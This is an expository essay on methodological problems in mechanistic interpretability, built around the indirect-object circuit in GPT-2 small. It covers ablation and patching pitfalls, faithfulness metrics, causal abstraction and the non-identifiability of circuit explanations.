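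The hardest requirement to meet is that the intervention change only one property. Researchers cannot check every other property, and some properties always occur together in the test data. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the last clause. Erasing either fact from the activations could easily erase the other, and a drop in performance would not show which one the model had been using. Harding recommends running the intervention on inputs where the properties do not occur together, such as sentences in which a third person is the subject. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent if no intervention can separate them.

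## How far do ablation and patching experiments establish relevance?

Experimenters can sometimes separate properties that usually occur together. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary sentence, the S-Inhibition Heads could pass on the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (the second name in the sentence), which coincide in an ordinary sentence. Wang and colleagues built sentences that changed one and kept the other, and patched in activations from the earlier heads that detect the repetition. When the position differed, the gap between the two names' logits fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When only the name differed, it fell by less than 8% of that amount. So the circuit "removes" a repeated name mostly by lowering attention to one position, whatever name is there.

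This circuit is a good example of what patching can establish. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls it the most studied circuit in any language model, and much of that study has been critical.

### The circuit and its scores

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

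| Heads | Role in the Mary sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Pass on the same position by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition (4) | At the last token, use this position to lower later attention to "John" |
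| Name Mover (3) | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover (8) | Copy "Mary" when the Name Mover Heads are missing |

To judge the circuit as a whole, they compared it with the full model *M*. Let F(*M*) be the model's average gap between the right name's logit and the wrong one's, and let F(*C*) be the average gap when everything outside the circuit *C* is ablated. They proposed three criteria:

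- Faithfulness: |F(*M*) − F(*C*)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every subset *K* of the circuit, |F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)| should be small. The circuit and the model should still agree after both lose the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part *v* of the circuit, there should be some subset *K* of the other parts such that removing *v* after *K* changes the gap noticeably.

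The first criterion is a narrow form of behavioural faithfulness, because it compares one average rather than the outputs for each sentence. The model's gap was 3.56, and the circuit recovered 87% of it, falling short by 0.46. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

Completeness is much harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets, then whole groups of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They also searched for bad cases by building the removed set *K* one part at a time, always adding the part that most increased the disagreement. Removing some of the resulting subsets left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap. They acknowledge that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging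 tests".

Faithfulness is not enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, along with some others. It did at least as well on faithfulness, scoring 0.1 (lower is better), but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. Faithfulness scores alone would have given no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence that repetition matters. But the model still chose "Mary" 77% of the time, with a much smaller average gap (1.23). That result doesn't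 fit either the three-step procedure or the rival subject rule well.

### The score depends on how the rest is ablated

Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher must make when testing a circuit: what counts as a component, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what value to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

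They then retested the circuit for the Mary sentence. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. Scores were lower when they substituted values from single runs instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of particular ones. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis concerns particular connections at particular positions, yet the tests that best match it gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit typically favored the right name by a wider margin than the whole model did. The score also rose with the number of reference sentences used to compute the averages.

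The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gap is 5 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 4 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.3/5.1, or 84%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives (80% + 300%)/2, or 190%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A score of 87% therefore measures average behavior, and on many individual sentences the circuit does not behave like the model.

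Part of this sensitivity arises because different ablations remove different information, as Miller and colleagues illustrate with a tiny transformer. Its weights come from a compiler rather than training, so its procedure is known in advance. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection contributes only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems essential, but substituting a value from another input of the same length preserves it, so the connection then seems dispensable. Three automatic methods for finding circuits appeared to make mistakes when judged against the connections that matter under zero ablation, but all three were perfect when judged against those that matter under their own kind of ablation.

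The choice of what value to substitute in an ablation is partly a choice of which contrast to explain. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For example, Wang and colleagues substitute averages, so their explanation leaves out why the model outputs a name at all. Zero ablation would suit someone who wants to include that.

This reply does not cover choices such as the number of reference sentences and the order of averaging, however, because they do not correspond to different questions about GPT-2 small. When such choices change a score, the researcher should report the range. The problem is not confined to one circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 3.48 and another 0.07, where a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Including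 more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily.

### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once and were surprised to find that the gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, had begun to copy "Mary" instead. They suspect, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite later work by McGrath and colleagues that found similar compensation in large language models.

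Ablating components one at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose components A and B each produce a signal of 3, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the output at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who ran only the single ablations would conclude that neither component matters, although together they produce the whole output.

The completeness criterion catches this error. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since it outputs 3 like the full network. But if we remove A from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs 3. A circuit containing A and B is complete, and it is also minimal, because once B is removed, removing A changes the output from 3 to 0.

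Ablation results can still leave it unclear what happens on a normal run. In each of these three arrangements, the normal output is 3:

| How the output arises | Remove A | Remove A and B | Remove A, hold B at its recorded value | Remove both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of A and B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A alone, with B at 0 unless A is missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The smaller of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

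The first two arrangements give the same results under ordinary ablation but need different explanations. In the first, both signals are present and either would be enough to produce the output, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the second, A alone produces the output and B is a backup, which they call preemption. The two arrangements give different results when the experimenter ablates A while holding B at its recorded value, as Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires.

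This also explains why two of Wang and colleagues' findings do not conflict. The Name Mover Heads mattered a great deal in their path patching experiments, which changed only a head's direct effect on the logits, so other attention heads could not respond. The same heads hardly mattered when Wang and colleagues ablated them and let the rest of the model respond. The Name Mover Heads contribute to the answer on a normal run, but the model can still answer without them.

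The practical remedy is to ablate several components together, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. The combinations that showed the circuit was incomplete mostly included heads from several of the seven groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret these combinations. Finding no effect from ablating a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head is irrelevant.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

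Ablation can miss a component that matters if other components compensate for its removal. Makelov and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which patching seems to reveal a feature in a place the network does not normally use.

The problem arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. They measure how far the activation extends along the direction *v* on two runs, giving *p* and *p*′, then add (*p*′ − *p*)*v* to the first run's activation and leave the rest of it unchanged.

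Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network outputs its input. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always 0.

The units are (1, 0, 1) in a run with input 1 and (5, 0, 5) in a run with input 5. We patch the first run from the second along the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch divides this difference equally between the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the direction stores the input, although on normal runs the first unit cannot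 affect the output and the second never changes.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. To find where the model encodes which of the two names comes first, they used distributed alignment search, a method from causal abstraction research that trains a direction so that patching it has a chosen effect. They searched an MLP that lies between the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads but contributes little to the task. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit gap by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, increased the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

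Makelov and colleagues found another direction in the residual stream whose effect shrank much less under the same correction. Patching it reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference, and by 127.5% after the correction. Patching a direction can therefore work if there is further evidence that the model uses it. They think the same algebra may explain why editing a layer can change a fact a model has learned, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact.

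Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. Their best argument is against the test that removes the part of a direction with no effect on the output. Everyone agrees that the third unit in the three-unit network carries the signal. But that unit's direction also has a part with no effect, because moving the second unit down by 1 and the third up by 2 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched from input 5 into input 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected the third unit's direction.

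They also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model switch names in at most 4.2% of cases, while their own studies often find much higher success rates, such as about 85% in one language model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components contribute to the same signal, so one that reliably shifts the logits halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

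Wu and colleagues are right that the test is not decisive, but the comparison with the full MLP does not depend on it. On a normal run, the MLP produces its whole activation, and replacing all of it with the activation from the other sentence did not move the model towards the other name. The patched direction had its effect only by creating a combination of values that the model does not normally produce. Wu and colleagues may reasonably call this effect a fact about the model's latent causal structure, but it does not show how GPT-2 small completes the Mary sentence when nobody intervenes.

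Harding's use criterion helps in the three-unit case. A probe could still recover the original input perfectly from the third unit after any change along the misleading direction, so such a change would not count as erasing the input.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

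- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

They tested six published circuits. The two that researchers had built by hand into small transformers passed all three tests. None of the four discovered in trained transformers passed the equivalence test. Of these four, the circuit that continues repeated patterns passed the other two tests, and one that completes documentation for computer code passed only the minimality test. The circuit for the Mary sentence and one that completes a span of years with a later year failed all three.

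The failure on minimality does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because the two tests treat redundancy differently. If two components produce equal signals and the output is the larger of the two, removing one component changes nothing, so its connection is unnecessary by Shi and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues' definition allows the researcher to remove the other component first, and removing this one then changes the output. Their definition is the better guide to what belongs in the explanation of a network that contains backups, while Shi and colleagues' is better for finding the smallest set of parts that can do the task. Another difference is that Shi and colleagues test connections, so a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

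The ideals are very strict. Shi and colleagues also devised looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and they report that the discovered circuits are far from random parts of the model. Their results therefore count against the claim that these circuits contain everything involved in the task and nothing else, but not against the weaker claim that they contain important parts.

Replication would normally help to settle such questions, but this circuit is so well known that some replications provide little evidence. Researchers now use AI agents to search for circuits, and a natural way to score an agent is to compare its answer with the published one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe this circuit as a published result, including the roles of several kinds of head. An agent built on such a model may therefore report the Name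 Mover Heads by reproducing what the model learned in training. Researchers still choose the task partly because so much has been written about it, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* explains. Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

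Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the two are associated, but the layer may not help to produce refusals, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about intervention, but only for the prompts and changes tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it in fact answered.

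Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers. They found that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the evidence supported, for example when a paper said that activations "encode" a property because a probe could detect it. This result depends heavily on how they assigned verbs to rungs. They say that such wording may only be a convention of the field, and that the papers' findings need not be unreliable.

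Joshi and colleagues' clearest case is the inference from "these components are sufficient" to "these components are necessary", which can fail. When the output is the larger of A and B, restoring A alone can bring the output back, so A is sufficient, but removing A changes nothing, so A is not necessary. When the output is the smaller of the two, A is necessary but not sufficient. Testing only one of these properties can therefore miss what testing the other would reveal. They endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's recommendation to test both, by restoring normal activations in a corrupted run and corrupting activations in a normal one.

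Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without extra supervision, which seems too pessimistic for simple claims about activations. Anyone can run GPT-2 small on the same sentence twice, once normally and once with a head ablated, and the difference is the effect of that ablation on that sentence. Doctors cannot make the same comparison for a patient, because they cannot give the patient a drug and also see what would have happened without it.

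"Without this head" can mean several things, because the experimenter has to choose what replaces the head's output and whether other heads may respond. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that counterfactuals require a model that specifies what stays fixed. Their warning applies more strongly to claims about meaning. To support the claim that a model represents refusal along a direction that controls it, they want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompt, is specific to refusal, and combines properly with the rest of the model's computation.

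### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to say why their evidence supports one mechanism over others. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state the assumptions under which the data determine it. Economists still argue about these assumptions, but readers know what they are.

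Lin and Liu first examined ten papers from four branches of the field. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else must be true, and three more partly did so. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim. Both were mainly about the failures of existing methods, and one was the paper by Makelov and colleagues. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again recorded no such section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers used a score in place of an argument about assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

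These numbers are weak evidence about the field, as Lin and Liu partly admit. They chose the first ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers saw titles, abstracts and publication details but not full texts, so they could not tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They agreed only modestly about how much each paper disclosed (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

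The audit is also unfair to Wang and colleagues. It says that they patched 10 heads, when their circuit has 26, and it faults them for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. It records no test that could have counted against their claim, although their completeness criterion tests whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses, and they reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

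The proposal does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
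5. Discuss what follows if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the Mary circuit: the circuit includes every pathway that does the task, patching does not activate other pathways, and the logit gap captures the behaviour of interest. The first is doubtful because tests on the subsets showed that the circuit is incomplete. Makelov and colleagues' result is relevant to the second, but it concerns patching along directions, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly patched whole heads. The third holds if the question is how the model chooses between two names, but not if it is why the model outputs a name at all.

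Lin and Liu answer the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions and tests. That may be optimistic, but even a routine list would make it easier to see which experiment to run next. The requirement would also add little burden, since researchers can avoid it by not making causal claims.

### From an ablation result to an explanation

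Wang and colleagues' main result is fairly modest once its conditions are stated. When they fixed all but 26 attention heads at their averages and left the MLPs running, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its average preference for the right name on their templates. This is causal evidence that, in this one model and under those conditions, the 26 heads are enough to produce most of that preference.

Stronger claims require different experiments. To show that the model depends on a head, researchers have to ablate it together with its likely substitutes. To show that the head contributes on normal runs, they have to hold the other heads at their recorded values. Showing that the heads carry out the three-step procedure takes a further experiment, in which researchers change an intermediate result, such as the position of the repeated name, and check that the later steps change as the procedure implies.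 Wang and colleagues did this for the position but not for every step.

The passages that repeat "Mary" show that the procedure can stop fitting when the sentences change only slightly, so a claim about other sentences requires testing them too. To call this *the* circuit, researchers would also have to show that no other circuit, and no other account of the same heads, passes the same tests.

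## Can incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well?

Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose a model is *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, and the data fit *y* = 5*x* perfectly. Then *a* and *b* could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, and more data of the same kind would never show which pair is right, so only the sum is identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations. Researchers first fix what they want to explain and which tests an explanation must pass. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate then passes.

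If several incompatible explanations pass the same tests, the tests have not shown that any of them describes how the network actually works. Méloux and colleagues say that circuit researchers never state the assumption of identifiability (that only one explanation fits) but write as if it held, for example when Wang and colleagues speak of discovering "the circuit".

### Two ways to compute "exclusive or"

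Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One procedure for computing it checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, and returns 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
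|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are all the possible inputs, so the answers alone can't distinguish the "not-both" procedure from the "only-one" procedure, but an intervention can. Suppose we run each procedure with both inputs at 1, but replace the result of its first check with the result from a run where A is 1 and B is 0. In the not-both procedure, "at least one" stays at 1 and "not both" stays at 0, so the answer is still 0. In the only-one procedure, "only A" changes from 0 to 1, and so does the answer.

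### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction formalizes this kind of comparison between an algorithm and a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. For the not-both procedure, the high-level model computes three variables from the inputs: *P* (at least one), *Q* (not both) and *R* (the answer, which is 1 if *P* and *Q* are both 1).

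The low-level model is the network. Take a small hand-built one with three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

- *u* = max(0, A − B), *v* = max(0, B − A), *w* = max(0, A + B − 1)
- *s* = max(0, *u* + *v* + *w*), *d* = max(0, *w* − *u* − *v*)

The network answers 1 if *s* − *d* is greater than ½, and otherwise 0.

| A | B | *u* | *v* | *w* | *s* | *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
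| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An alignment map specifies which activations stand for which variable. Let *s* stand for *P*, *d* for *Q* (with *Q* = 1 when *d* is 0), and the network's answer for *R*. The other three neurons stand for nothing. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which an alignment divides the low-level variables into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable and one for the leftovers, and gives a rule for reading a value off each block.

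An interchange intervention then tests the alignment. It is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source and record *s*.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite *s* with the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, using *P*, and compare the two answers.

With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the high-level model takes *P* = 1 from the source and keeps *Q* = 1 from the base, so it predicts 1. In the network, *s* becomes 1 and *d* stays at 0, so the network outputs 1 as predicted, even though it outputs 0 on both inputs without intervention.

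Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs on which the two answers match. Here, all 16 pairs for each variable match for both *P* and *Q*. The general condition is τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)), where *L*ᵢ is the network under intervention *i*, τ translates network states into states of the high-level model *H*, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that researchers are also evaluating the translation of interventions. The claim that a network "computes *at least one*" is therefore incomplete without the location of that value and a method for reading it.

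The only-one procedure fits this network just as well. Here *u* stands for "only A" and *v* for "only B". With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in the source's value of "only A" should change the answer to 1. In the network, *u* becomes 1 while *w* is still 1, which makes *s* = 2 and *d* = 0, so the network's answer is 1, as expected. Every other pair matches too.

### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

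Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations that fit the same trained network equally well. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, and chose this size so that they could examine every candidate explanation instead of relying on a search that might miss some. They tested two sequences of steps that researchers use to explain networks.

Circuit researchers usually find the parts first and interpret them afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues listed the subsets of the network's neurons and connections and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits so that the gates agreed with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 assignments in all, an average of about 536 per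 circuit.

The other order starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it, usually with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested only the two procedures in the table above. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each procedure.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

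Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every candidate in a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is better or worse there.

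### Which of these accounts are rivals?

The counts overstate the disagreement, because some accounts differ only in their labels. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56 candidates, that passed the interchange tests. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "it is not the case that either both are 1 or neither is", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two add a redundant step. All four therefore express the not-both procedure, although they sometimes place it in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "alignment class" for a set of alignments that yield the same interpretation, and counting classes would give a fairer total.

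Other accounts describe different stages of one computation. The hand-built network fits both XOR procedures because its first layer separates "only A" from "only B", and its second layer uses that result to work out "at least one" and "not both". Each procedure correctly describes part of what happens, and a fuller account would include all of these steps. It would be wrong to say that the network uses one procedure rather than the other.

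Méloux and colleagues define two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying but name different algorithms or different locations. This definition is too broad because it counts the two accounts of the hand-built network as incompatible. A better test is whether two accounts predict different results for the same physical change to the network. For example, the claim that *u* stands for "at least one" predicts that the output for (1, 1) will stay at 0 when *u* is overwritten with its value from (1, 0). The output is actually 1, so the claim is false.

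Many of the 85 circuits probably are rivals in this sense. If one circuit includes a neuron and another leaves it out, they may imply different answers about whether that neuron contributes on a normal run. An experimenter could settle this by ablating the neuron while holding the others at their recorded values. Méloux and colleagues' interchange score swaps only one variable at a time, and swapping two together would be a stricter test. The clock and the pizza were also rivals in this sense, and further experiments distinguished them.

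The XOR results are therefore strong evidence that the usual tests are too weak to single out one explanation, but weaker evidence that thousands of incompatible explanations would pass every test someone could run.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

In these examples, each variable had its own neurons. This is rare in trained networks, so researchers apply a reversible transformation to a layer's activations and look for the variables in the new coordinates. They nearly always use a rotation or another linear map, as in distributed alignment search, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

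Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a suitable map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has, for each possible answer, some state that leads to it.
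- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The hand-built network shows how this can happen. An algorithm could store the two inputs as *M* = A and *N* = B and do all its computation in the final step. One can read *M* and *N* off the network's first layer, because *u* + *w* equals A and *v* + *w* equals B for all four inputs. Yet the algorithm seems a poor description of that layer, which has already separated "only A" from "only B".

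Suppose the alignment map uses *M*, *N* and *w* as its coordinates, which makes it linear. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base's *M* with the source's gives *M* = 1, *N* = 1 and *w* = 0. The corresponding neuron values are *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, and the network outputs 1. The lazy algorithm predicts 0, since both stored inputs are now 1. For swaps of *M* under this map, the network and the algorithm agree on only 12 of the 16 base–source pairs.

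Suppose we replace the third coordinate with *r* = *w* − *MN*, which is 0 for all four inputs. We translate back with *w* = *r* + *MN*, then *u* = *M* − *w* and *v* = *N* − *w*. The same swap now gives *w* = 1 and *u* = *v* = 0, so the network answers 0. Adding this one multiplication turns a poor match into a perfect one, with all 16 pairs matching for both variables.

The multiplication does part of the computation. After each swap, it computes whether both stored inputs are 1 and sets the neurons to the values they would have had for those inputs. A sufficiently flexible map can do this for any algorithm. It identifies the input from the state of the layer, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and selects a state that makes the later layers produce that output.

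Sutter and colleagues call the proof a case of "extreme overfitting". The proof requires perfect information about the network, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. They therefore ran experiments with three kinds of map: neurons taken as they are, linear maps, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear.

In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, the fit became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy even on an untrained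 network with random weights.

They also tested four language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models and scored 100% on versions with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of the largest model. The non-linear maps could be simpler the longer that model had trained.

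These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't choose the right name, so the map must have supplied that ability, and the perfect score is no evidence about how the model completes a sentence. But the experiments did not succeed with every algorithm. One that copies the first object and does the rest in a single step stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

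The "dilemma" of their title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while researchers who allow any map can find whatever they look for. Small recurrent networks can store sequences of symbols non-linearly, so the risk of missing something is real. But Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable encoded that way.

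### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and compare it to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a computation is only a sequence of states, then almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because someone can always label the object's states to fit. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that even this requirement is not enough if the parts can be arbitrary functions of the object's state.

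Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep a permissive definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some allowed translation of the system. They would allow any reversible translation, because even an ugly one shows how to control the system as the algorithm describes. They find it hard to see what more we could ask of an explanation if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time.

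Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation claim explains much. Suppose a system has to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way. It works out whether the first pair match, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately working out whether the second pair match. A reversible translation can still recover whether the second pair match, because they match exactly when the system's two results are equal. To change only the recovered variable for the first pair, an experimenter would have to replace the rule that computes the final answer rather than just overwrite a stored value. On the permissive definition, the system still implements the algorithm that compares each pair. But if a child solved the task this way, they say, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the second pair match.

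Such an explanation lacks generality. People usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will act on new inputs or after more training. A child who compares each pair of shapes and faces should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she feeds the arrows into the same comparison. A map fitted to the old examples gives no reason to expect success with arrows. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a good explanation has to suit the aims, interests and background knowledge of the people who use it. They cite work in which finding causal variables with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

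In the hand-built network, *u*, *v* and *w* are all 0 when A and B are both ½. The lazy algorithm's map then gives 0 for both stored inputs, which is wrong. The description of *u* as the amount by which A exceeds B, or 0 if it doesn't, is still correct. Both accounts fit the four original inputs perfectly, but only the description of *u* generalizes to this new one.

This reply is convincing about what makes an explanation useful, but less so as a defence of the permissive definition. Under that definition, an untrained Pythia model implements the procedure for choosing "Mary", which is far from what researchers mean by the claim. Geiger and colleagues' own argument suggests counting only the parts that also carry out the procedure on inputs not used to fit the map.

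### Is there one true decomposition?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from their "no miracles" argument that a network has only one ideal account, its ur-explanation. They add that if a circuit passes statistical tests like those of Shi and colleagues, we have reason to believe it roughly matches the ur-explanation.

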